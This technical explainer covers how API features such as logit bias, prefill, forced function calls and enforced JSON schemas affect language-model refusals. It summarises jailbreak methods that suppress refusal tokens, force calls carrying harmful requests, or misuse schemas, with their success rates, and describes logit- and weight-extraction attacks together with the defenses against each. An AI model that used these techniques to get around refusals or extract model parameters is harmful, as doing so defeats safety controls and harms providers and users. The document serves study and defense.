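Early work on these attacks, some of it under the name enforced decoding, mostly assumed more access than a logit bias setting gives. The survey *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes several methods that use the model's output probabilities to steer generation. One pushes the model toward low-ranked tokens, and another suppresses refusal tokens while promoting agreeing ones early in the answer. The survey rates these methods as highly competitive with attacks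 that need the model's gradients, but notes that they may work less well through an API that hides the probabilities.

Later attackers combined suppression with prefill. *Strategic Deflection* (2025) describes one such attack, LogitsTrap, which forces the opening of the answer and then penalizes words common in refusals. Combining the two helps because the model can still turn to a refusal a sentence after a forced opening, and penalizing refusal words doesn't by itself start a harmful answer. The penalized words include "no" and "against", along with misspellings, but the list leaves out punctuation marks so that the text stays fluent.

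The paper's defense is designed for cases where an attacker can block refusals. It trains the model to deflect by giving a harmless answer on a related subject. This training changes how the model ranks its other answers, which addresses the weakness that remains when a refusal has zero probability.

### Raising the odds of a refusal

A provider can apply the adjustment in the opposite direction, toward refusal words, but a fixed bias would also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If a jailbreak prompt has lowered the chance of a refusal to 10%, a bias of +5 on the refusal opener raises it to 94%. On a harmless question that the model would have refused one time in a thousand, the same bias raises the refusal rate to 13%. A useful defense has to raise the chance of refusal a lot for harmful requests and hardly at all for others.

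Xu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *SafeDecoding* (2024). They fine-tuned a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests and ran it next to the original. For tokens that both models rank highly, the server computes

new(v) = P(v) + α × (P_copy(v) − P(v)), where α sets the strength,

and rescales the results to add up to one. If a jailbreak has lowered the original's chance of refusing to 0.10 and the copy's is 0.50, an α of 2 gives 0.10 + 2 × 0.40 = 0.90. On a harmless question the two models nearly agree. With 0.001 for the original and 0.002 for the copy, the result is only 0.003. The server makes the adjustment only for the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin, and then lets the original model continue alone, which keeps the added cost small. Xu and colleagues reported that it reduced the success of jailbreaks on several open-weight models with little loss of helpfulness.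 Those models date from 2023, and the method can only be as selective as the copy. If the copy also refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous, the formula amplifies the mistake.

*The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar, 2026) describes contrastive logit steering, which runs a single model under two system prompts, one safe and one unrestricted, and takes the difference between the resulting hidden states. Projecting this difference onto the vocabulary shows which tokens the safe prompt makes more likely, and refusal words are prominent among them. Subtracting the difference weakens refusals, and adding it makes the model harder to jailbreak, both without retraining.

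Across seven model families, the results depended on where in the computation a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama 3.1 separates them late, and the attack on it reached a 95% success rate in about one second. Qwen 2.5 separates them earlier, partway through its layers. Callers of a hosted model can't reproduce the attack with logit bias because they can't see the hidden states. The provider can see them, so the technique favors the defender on hosted models. Anyone running an open-weight model can see them too.

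### Recovering logits that the API hides

Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to read the model's scores. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API could return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the caller could add a bias between -100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens. Five tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of 100,000, but a large enough bias brings any token into the top five, and simple algebra then removes the effect of the bias.

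The method needs a reference token r that remains visible, such as the model's first choice. The caller adds a bias B to a hidden token i. If N is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias, the API reports

l_i = z_i + B − log N

l_r = z_r − log N.

The caller doesn't know N, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_i − z_r = l_i − l_r − B.

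Suppose the reference token has a logit of 10 and a probability of 60%, and the hidden token has a logit of −5. The hidden token's probability is about 1 in 5 million, far too low for the API to show. With B = 20, its logit rises to 15 and it becomes the most likely token. The API now reports log probabilities of −0.011 for the hidden token and −5.011 for the reference. The difference is 5, and subtracting the bias of 20 gives −15, the gap between the two original logits. The caller learns only this gap, not the logits themselves, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

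Each query can reveal the logits of four hidden tokens relative to the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by also using logit bias to force the output. A very large bias on one token makes the model repeat it, while a smaller bias on four others keeps them among the tokens whose probabilities are returned. Each repetition lengthens the text, so every new position gives the logits of those four tokens in a new context. The recovered values agreed with the true ones to about 23 bits on average, close to the full precision of the usual 32-bit number format.

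### From logits to the last layer

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns h into the logits z = Wh. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 4,096 numbers, all 100,000 logits depend on only those 4,096 numbers.

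A toy model with four tokens and two hidden numbers shows how this reveals the size. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt with the hidden state (3, 2) gives (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists. An observer who sees only logits can therefore count two independent lists and conclude that the model's hidden dimension, or width, is two.

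Measurements contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of logits into independent directions and gives the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For LLaMA 65B, it came within two of the true width of 8,192.

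The directions also give the matrix W, though not in its original form. If Q is the table of logits from many prompts and H holds their hidden states, then Q = WH. The decomposition yields WG, where G is an unknown square matrix with as many rows as the hidden state has numbers. Queries cannot fully determine G, because adding a suitable transformation to the model's earlier layers and undoing it in the last one leaves every output unchanged.

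With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
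| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full layer only for ada and babbage. After they aligned the extracted weights with the true ones, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered much the same method at the same time and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted measurements can only raise the count. Known models of that width mostly have around 7 billion parameters. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not published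 the figure.

An outsider with only the last layer can't run the model or get around its safety training. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, and didn't expect the method to extend past the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. They considered the attack important because it was the first to precisely steal any part of a deployed transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should leave the leak open, since customers could use it to check which model they are getting. If the logits change but the set of possible logit lists stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set changes too, the provider has probably updated the whole model.

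### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers had the idea in 2020 but only realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the affected companies that December and gave them 90 days. Google then restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic did not need to change anything because its API had never offered logit bias.

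In OpenAI's API, the bias still affected which token the model wrote but stopped affecting the reported log-probabilities. A user who had relied on large biases to make the API report the probabilities of chosen tokens described the change in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. In the example above, the model would still choose the hidden token with a bias of 20, but the API would report the same top five tokens as without the bias.

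This fix makes extraction take more queries but doesn't prevent it, because the model's chosen token still reveals information about the logits. With randomness turned off, the model always writes the token with the highest biased logit, so a caller can search for the smallest bias that makes it write a given token. That bias is roughly the gap between the token's logit and the highest one. If the gap is 15, the model writes the token at a bias of 50 or 25 but not at 12.5, so the caller knows the gap is between 12.5 and 25. Ten such queries narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit at 18 bits of precision. The original attack needed a quarter of a query per logit, so the fix multiplied the number of queries by about fifteen.

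Finlayson and colleagues noted that removing logit bias would have blocked every method known at the time, but honest callers would have lost a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. Other options included adding noise to the logits, which makes answers worse, and limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, which requires the provider to track users and stop them from opening extra accounts.

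In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) showed in October that the chosen tokens reveal more than the gaps between logits. Computers store logits with limited precision, and the spacing between neighboring numbers doubles at each power of two, so it is twice as wide just above 32 as just below. Suppose the two leading logits are 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. The gap is 2 in both models, and all the probabilities are the same. Now add 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the first model, the second logit should be slightly above 32, but the computer rounds it down to exactly 32. The two logits are then tied, and the server chooses the first token if it breaks ties in that token's favor. In the second model, both sums are just below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the difference, so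 the server chooses the second token.

By choosing such biases carefully, Chen and Gong recovered the logits themselves, including the shared constant that earlier attacks couldn't determine. They succeeded on all 128 test prompts with Qwen3-0.6B in each of three widely used open-source servers (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), using about 118 calls per prompt on average. They also extracted the complete last layer of a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary, up to the usual unknown transformation. All the models were small (at most 4 billion parameters) and ran on the researchers' own machines. The attack requires the logits to stay identical between queries, but in a separate test they shifted slightly when the batch size changed, as it might on a busy commercial server. The server can counter the attack with little extra computation by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before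 adding the bias. In controlled tests, this removed every difference the attack relies on and left the chosen tokens unchanged.

### What callers can still set

OpenAI's reference page for its older Chat Completions interface still lists logit bias, along with up to 20 log-probabilities per position, up from five in early 2024. For the newest reasoning models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the latter two don't return log-probabilities. The guide's list of unsupported parameters doesn't include logit bias, which leaves open whether these models accept it.

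Microsoft was more explicit in 2025 and listed both logit bias and log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure cloud. Developers have found out by trial and error what some other models support. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, though some requests for more than one alternative token failed with a server error. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had recommended separating the two in this way.

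## Forcing a function call

A forced function call changes the form of the whole answer, whereas logit bias changes the odds of single tokens. In a weather lookup, for example, the model returns the function's name and the argument "Paris". The caller's software then looks up the temperature and sends it back, and the model writes a reply to the user. The model never runs the function and only reads the caller's description of it, which OpenAI inserts into the system message, the instructions at the start of the conversation.

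In automatic mode, the default, the model can answer in words instead of calling a function, but the caller can force a call. Albert (2024), *Tool choice*, shows this in a notebook that Anthropic has since updated for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. The model has two functions, a calculator and one that records sentiment scores for a tweet. Given a tweet about an incredible meal in automatic mode, the model calls neither function and responds with a question about what the meal was. When the caller forces the sentiment function, the model returns scores of 0.95 for positive, 0.02 for negative and 0.03 for neutral. The model uses 159 tokens of reasoning in the automatic run and none in the forced one.

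The sentiment function accepts only numbers, so a model forced to call it has nowhere to write a refusal. Albert also builds a text-message assistant that must always call a function, and one of its functions sends a text to the user. When the user types gibberish, the model calls this function and writes that it didn't understand. It could decline a harmful request in the same way. Forcing a call therefore prevents an ordinary conversational refusal, but the model can still refuse in a free-text argument if the function has one.

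### The 2024 attack

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, showed that the models of the time rarely used that opportunity. They put a harmful request in a function's description, made the answer a required text argument, and forced the model to call the function. The function didn't need to exist, because the arguments the model returned already contained the harmful text. Pelrine and colleagues had earlier tried and failed to jailbreak GPT-4 through functions. Wu and colleagues attribute that failure to supplying the harmful request as an argument and looking for the harmful text in the model's final reply.

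The researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. GPT-4-1106-preview, one of the six models they attacked, also judged the answers. For every request, they prepared five versions of the function, each meant to produce a different type of text, and stopped at the first success. For comparison, they ran three existing attacks that disguise harmful requests as code to complete.

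| Model | First version only | Up to five versions | Best of the three code attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 88% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 46% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The attack's average success rate was 97% with up to five versions and 85% with only the first. Wu and colleagues report that their attack beat the others on every model, but that result depends on the extra versions. With one version, it tied with the best code attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did worse on GPT-4o.

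Hiding a function call's arguments from users does not necessarily make a product safe, because the model can repeat harmful text from them in its final reply. In a further test, the researchers got GPT-4o to do this for 96% of the requests. They also built a custom version of ChatGPT that used a function in this way, and it produced harmful answers to all 50 requests.

All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. In July 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Beyond the Prompt* that an accumulated history of function calls can also weaken refusals. They tested six commercial models from five providers.

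### What happened when the model could decline

The function descriptions in Wu and colleagues' attack also contained familiar jailbreak devices, such as a fictional setting, so the high success rates alone don't show how much the forced call contributed. To find out, the researchers switched to automatic mode and kept everything else the same. In a separate test, they put the function's description into an ordinary chat message. They gave results for three models.

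| Model | Forced call | Automatic mode | Same text in a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 49 of the 50 requests when the function call was compulsory and on one when it was optional. Making the call optional reduced the success rate by 64 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

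The arithmetic is similar to that of prefill:

P(harmful argument) = P(call) × P(harmful argument | call).

Forcing the call sets the first factor to 1. If the second factor were the same in both modes, GPT-4o would have made the call for about 2% of the requests in automatic mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 35% and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 37%. These estimates are rough because a model that can decline may do so mostly on the worst requests. It would then make more calls than estimated but write harmful arguments in fewer of them.

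The drop in automatic mode strongly supports one of Wu and colleagues' three explanations for the attack's success, that a forced call leaves the model unable to decline. "Unable" is too strong, because the required argument was free text and the model could have written a refusal there, though it seldom did. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a chat answer. A forced call replaces those words with the opening of a function call, where the model may have had little training in refusing.

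The researchers also suggest that models receive less safety training for function arguments than for chat. They cite the much lower success rates when the same text appeared in a chat message. But that test changed two things, since the model was writing an ordinary reply and was also free to decline. Comparing chat with automatic mode is fairer because the model could decline in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were much more vulnerable in automatic mode than in chat, which supports the researchers' explanation. GPT-4o was slightly less vulnerable, by only five requests. Even for Claude and Gemini, weaker training may not be the whole reason, since the text may have looked more suspicious in a chat message.

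The third explanation is missing filters. Google's API for Gemini 1.5 Pro had a separate filter that checked the model's inputs and outputs. It blocked 34% and 30% of the requests in two of the code attacks but none in the function attack. Wu and colleagues consider this a secondary reason, because a filter can only block harmful text and doesn't affect whether the model writes it. The evidence also comes from a single provider.

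### The defenses and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tested one defense while still forcing the function call. They reminded the model to check whether the function is safe and to apologize in the argument if it is harmful, and they tried the reminder in two positions.

| Model | No reminder | After the user's message | After the function's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 100% | 10% | 10% |
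| GPT-4o | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 0% | 0% |

The models could therefore refuse during a forced call, at least when a reminder told them how. Attackers write both the message and the function's description and would leave the reminder out, so the provider would have to insert it. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to overcome the reminder or measure how often it made models reject legitimate calls. An apology can also cause trouble in ordinary software, where a program expecting a delivery address might save the apology instead.

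Wu and colleagues discussed other defenses without testing them. Safety training on function arguments would make the model more resistant, but developers would need new training examples, and the model might become less accurate at ordinary calls. Filters could check the arguments, but attackers might encode a request so that the model understands it and the filter doesn't. Providers could also allow only automatic mode, but honest developers would then have to write more precise prompts and could no longer be certain of getting the calls they need.

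### What providers allow now

In 2025, Anthropic told developers that it forced a call by prefilling the model's message. It still described the method this way in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 was the latest Opus model, and added that Claude would not write an explanation before the call even if the caller asked for one. By then, callers could no longer write their own prefill on new models, but they could still choose a function and have Anthropic's server write the opening of the call. Anthropic has since restricted callers of its most capable models to automatic mode or no calls at all.

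Forcing a call didn't work with extended thinking, a setting in which Claude reasons before it answers, or with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 accepted forced calls, but its successor doesn't, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic explained that these models always have thinking turned on, and a forced call would skip it, so the model would put its reasoning into the call's arguments. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 also return an error when a caller tries to force a call, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Albert notes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls.

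This reason concerns the quality of the model's reasoning, but the change probably makes the models safer too, because they can again refuse normally and can think before they act. Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS resisted prefill attacks much better when it could reason first, although that was a different model and a different attack.

Anthropic recommends that developers use automatic mode, name the function in an instruction and turn on strict schema enforcement. If an application requires a call at a certain point in a conversation, the developer can add a system message telling the model to make it. The model will usually comply but can still refuse in plain words. Developers who forced a call only to get valid JSON can request JSON output directly, which constrains the answer differently.

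OpenAI and Google offer similar settings under different names.

| What the caller wants | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| A call to any listed function | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| A call to one named function | The function's name | `tool` and the function's name | `ANY` and a list with one function |
| No calls | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

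OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, and Google's guide for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models both describe forced calls without any exception for reasoning models. A forced call doesn't have to prevent a model from reasoning, because a server can let the model write freely and apply a constraint only when the call begins, as the XGrammar-2 engine shows. The model still has to make the call, so whether it can refuse depends on what the arguments allow.

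The settings also differ in what they guarantee. OpenAI's forced setting produces exactly one call to the named function. Claude may call other functions as well, unless the caller turns this off. In one of Albert's examples, the caller forces Claude Haiku 5.5 to return sentiment scores for a tweet that contains a sum about adopting cats, and the model also calls the calculator. Google's `ANY` setting guarantees that the arguments match the function's schema, while Anthropic's models require the caller to turn on strict mode for this. OpenAI's Responses interface applies strict mode by default when it can adapt the schema to fit, but its older Chat Completions interface applies it only on request.

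Many developers force a call because they want correctly formatted arguments, but they can get these without removing the option to refuse. Google's `VALIDATED` setting, which the guide lists as a preview feature, lets the model either reply in words or make a call that matches the schema. Automatic mode with strict functions does much the same at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer then has to write code to handle replies in words, including refusals.

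## OpenAI's Structured Outputs and the problem of refusing under a schema

On August 6, 2024, OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which requires its models to follow a developer's schema. Before then, developers who wanted data in a fixed format often defined a function they never meant to run and read the data from the arguments the model generated for it. *OpenAI*, Willison's blog post on the launch, describes his use of this method in a plugin that extracts data from text. OpenAI had also offered a JSON mode since 2023, but it didn't require the model to follow a particular schema.

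A strictly enforced schema, such as one for an invoice, can leave a model no valid way to refuse, so OpenAI lets the model break the schema when it declines a request.

### From 93% to 100%

OpenAI first trained a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to understand complicated schemas. On OpenAI's own benchmark, this model's answers matched the schema 93% of the time without enforcement, while an older model, gpt-4-0613, scored below 40%. But even at 93%, a program that makes ten calls in a row gets ten valid answers only about 48% of the time, if failures are independent. OpenAI therefore added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%.

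That score covers only the format, and an answer can still break the schema if it reaches the length limit before the last bracket. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, described a rarer and more expensive failure in which a confused model keeps writing valid output without closing the object, so the customer waits until it reaches the length limit and pays for the useless tokens. This was one reason OpenAI didn't turn strict enforcement on by default, although Sanders recommended turning it on in 99% of cases.

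The guarantee also depends on OpenAI's servers working properly. OpenAI's status page notice *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024) records a fault that lasted about 50 hours in December 2024, during which some customers received output that broke their schemas. A second fault a week later lasted about an hour and a half, according to OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Output Responses* (2024).

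### The refusal field

When a model refuses under a schema, the API returns the refusal message in a separate field called "refusal". The developer's program can check that field before trying to read the JSON. OpenAI promises that the output will match the schema only if the response contains no refusal and was not interrupted. The field is still in use, and OpenAI's sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra includes it, though the sample contains no refusal.

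Sanders noted that with function calling, the model could write to the user as well as make the call, but an answer under a response schema contained only the JSON. Without the new field, the model could not have refused outside the JSON.

The three-token example from the first section shows how much this exception can matter. Suppose the server allows either a valid JSON opening or the start of a refusal:

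| Next token | No control | Schema only | Schema or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal opener | 0.97 | 0 | 0.98 |
| `{` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The mask still excludes "Sure", so the program never receives introductory text before the data. But the model refuses about as often as it would without the schema.

OpenAI may not do it this way. It has explained how its servers turn a schema into a grammar, but not how they allow for a refusal. The available details suggest the model writes the refusal itself. *Chat*, in OpenAI's API reference, describes the refusal as a message "generated by the model" and lists log-probabilities for its tokens separately from those for the answer. In the launch example, the refusal used 11 output tokens and ended with the normal stop reason, not "content_filter", which the API uses when OpenAI's filters remove content. However, a comment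 in the sample code of OpenAI's current guide attributes refusals to "the OpenAI safety system", though the next comment again refers to an explanation that the model generated.

OpenAI also hasn't explained whether a model can switch to a refusal after it has started the JSON. If it can't, a model that reaches a harmful field halfway through a harmless-looking form can refuse only inside that field. Wu and colleagues found that the models they tested seldom did this.

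### The Robust Intelligence audit

Within hours of the launch, the AI security company Robust Intelligence tested whether a custom schema could get past the model's refusals. Its report is on Cisco's blog. The company used SORRY-Bench, an open set of unsafe requests, and compared its schema with ordinary calls and function calls.

| Type of call | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 12.44% | 59.6% |
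| Function call | 15.78% | Not given |
| Custom schema | 52.89% | 30.2% |

The schema raised the share of harmful answers to 4.25 times its level in ordinary calls. The report omits the model's name and the number of requests, but the percentages are all consistent with 450 requests, which would mean 56, 71 and 238 harmful answers.

The drop in refusals explains only part of the increase. Harmful answers rose by about 40 percentage points while refusals fell by 29, so at least 11 points must have come from requests that the model had previously neither refused nor answered harmfully. The schema asked for a list of steps, which may have turned vague answers into specific ones.

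Robust Intelligence calls the attack enum-based and describes the required opening of each step as forced tokens, but the published code doesn't force them. Its enums fix only a few labels, such as a table's name, and the instructions go into a free text field. The required opening appears in that field's description, which the model reads, and in a check that the caller's program runs after the answer arrives. The description doesn't restrict which tokens the model can choose, and the check isn't sent to OpenAI's server, so the mask would have allowed any text in the field, including a refusal.

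When the model used the required opening, it was apparently following an instruction, which makes the attack closer to a prompt that tells a model how to begin than to prefill. The code closely follows the pattern of OpenAI's launch example, so a developer might easily assume that the server enforced every rule in the code.

To measure the schema's contribution, the company would have needed to put the same instruction in an ordinary message, as Wu and colleagues did in their study of function calls. Testing the same schema without the required opening would also have helped. The report describes neither comparison, so the 52.89% could reflect the wording, the schema or both.

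Harmful answers and refusals add up to about 83% of the attack's results. The report doesn't explain the other 17%, though it says that the attack eliminated benign responses. Some of these may be answers that the caller's program rejected for starting with the wrong words. The report also doesn't distinguish between refusals in the separate field that OpenAI built for them and apologies inside the JSON, so it can't show how often the model used that field.

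Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the result, and the report ends with an advertisement for its testing service and Cisco's AI security product. The report also presents Structured Outputs as a safety feature, while OpenAI had launched it mainly for reliable formatting and had promised only that the model could still refuse. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but they are preliminary and come from a hurried test. Robust Intelligence notified OpenAI and suggested countermeasures, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. Researchers later built attacks that put harmful text in parts of the schema the server does enforce, which test the mask more directly.

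### Anthropic's version

Anthropic offered schema enforcement more than a year after OpenAI. According to Anthropic's release notes, a public beta began on November 14, 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the feature left beta on Anthropic's own API on January 29, 2026. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which doesn't accept prefill. Even on older models that still accept prefill, callers can't combine it with a JSON schema.

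According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI has the same rule but signals refusals differently. With Anthropic, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal", and its text may not match the schema. Since the server reports the request as successful, a developer who monitors only error codes won't notice that the model refused.

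When Claude writes under a schema, the server also adds a system prompt that explains the required format, so Claude doesn't have to discover it as the mask blocks one token after another. The grammar doesn't apply to Claude's thinking, so Claude can reason freely about whether to help before it has to write any JSON.

Anthropic's feature supports fewer kinds of rules than OpenAI's. It returns an error for recursive schemas, such as OpenAI's example of web page elements inside other elements, and for schemas that set minimum or maximum values for numbers or limit the length of text. A developer who wants a rating from 1 to 5 has to check the range afterwards or list the five numbers as an enum. To limit complexity, the API also allows at most 24 optional fields across all the schemas in a request and stops compiling a schema after three minutes.

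Anthropic warns that Claude may change the capitalization of a value listed in an enum. If the schema permits "Conversation topic 3", for example, the answer may contain "Conversation Topic 3" without any error. A program that branches on the value should ignore capitalization when comparing it with the schema's values.

The companies also give conflicting advice about reasoning. At launch, OpenAI suggested adding a field for the model's reasoning steps because this could improve the final answer. In a Claude request, a field for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, because Anthropic tries to stop people from extracting its models' internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends requesting a short explanation instead. A developer who moves a harmless schema from OpenAI to Anthropic may therefore get refusals unrelated to the subject of the request.

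### Stopping an answer from outside

Anthropic can also stop an answer without relying on the model to refuse. Starting with the Claude 4 models, streaming classifiers check answers as Claude writes them, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If a classifier detects a violation of Anthropic's policies, the server ends the response with the stop reason "refusal".

The mask can't prevent this, because the classifier doesn't choose the next token. The classifier works even when the grammar allows no refusal and the schema has no free text field. Suppose Claude is summarizing a document under a schema and has written `{"summary": "The second` when a classifier intervenes. The server stops there, and the caller receives incomplete JSON, which Anthropic tells developers to discard.

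How Claude's own refusals work under a schema is less clear. *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes them from classifier refusals and describes them as standard text responses. But according to Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5, both types appear with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic says it is gradually bringing refusals together under that stop reason, so the first description may be out of date. The difference matters because an ordinary text refusal would violate a strict schema. If the server made no exception for it and the schema had no free text field, only the classifiers could stop the answer. Anthropic's promise that refusals take precedence suggests that the model itself can refuse despite the schema, but the company hasn't published how this works.

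Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The classifiers sort refused requests into categories, including cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity, biology and machine learning work can also trigger the classifiers.

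These false positives waste developers' time and sometimes cost them money. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it refused before Claude had written anything. It has since resumed charging in three categories where it measures few false positives: biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. It says the aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer always pays for the input and the text written so far.

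A developer can have the API retry a refused request on another Claude model, but every model the developer names must support the features in the request, or the API rejects it at the start. For about an hour after a successful retry, the API may send the rest of the conversation directly to the second model. Without a retry, the developer has to remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, because continuing the same conversation leads to more refusals.

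OpenAI's filters can also interrupt JSON output, in which case the caller sees the "content_filter" stop reason and may receive only part of the object. *Azure OpenAI* (Adriaan, 2024), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes an apparent false positive on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Adriaan was using GPT-4o to extract data from contracts and brochures, and reported that the structured response format set off the content filter, which Adriaan believed was a bug. This is one user's account, but it suggests that a filter can react to the format of a request as well as its subject.

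### Google's schema feature

Google's *Structured outputs*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, describes a similar feature. Unlike Anthropic, Google supports minimum and maximum values for numbers. It warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and tells developers to check the values in every answer.

Neither the guide's advice on good practice nor its list of limitations mentions refusals, but a developer could adapt one of its examples to allow them. In that example, Gemini 3.8 Flash classifies a message using a schema that accepts either details of the spam, including a reason, or a summary of a legitimate message. A similar schema could accept either an answer or a refusal.

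### What each design costs the developer

A provider or developer can handle refusals under a schema in four ways.

| Design | Example | What the developer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses outside the schema | OpenAI's refusal field | Check for a refusal before reading the JSON | Depends on the model choosing to refuse |
| The model refuses inside the schema | An alternative that holds a reason for declining | Write the alternative, explain it and handle it | A caller who wants harmful output can leave it out |
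| A classifier stops the answer | Anthropic's streaming classifiers | Discard partial JSON, then rephrase or retry | Stops some harmless work |
| None | A strict mask on a self-hosted server | Nothing, unless the developer adds a separate check | The model may have no way to refuse |

Returning a refusal outside the schema adds little work for an honest developer, whose program needs one extra condition and perhaps a message to show the user. The developer doesn't have to change the schema, and a caller can't remove the model's ability to refuse by writing a different one. But the design only preserves the model's existing tendency to refuse. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the model will fill in the schema and the refusal field will be empty.

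Putting the refusal inside the schema takes more planning. OpenAI requires the top level of a schema to be an object and doesn't allow a choice between alternatives there, so the choice has to go inside a field. A field called "result", for instance, could contain either a summary or a reason for declining. Anthropic counts each field that offers such a choice toward a limit of 16 per request. The order of the fields also matters because the model writes them in sequence. If the option to decline comes after the summary, the model reaches that option only after writing the summary.

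OpenAI similarly recommends telling the model to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. Otherwise, if someone sends a recipe to a program that extracts data from research papers, the model will try to fill in the title and authors and may invent them.

As with forced function calls, the model may also refuse less often in this form than in an ordinary answer, so a developer would have to test each model and schema. The provider can't rely on the design because the caller writes the schema.

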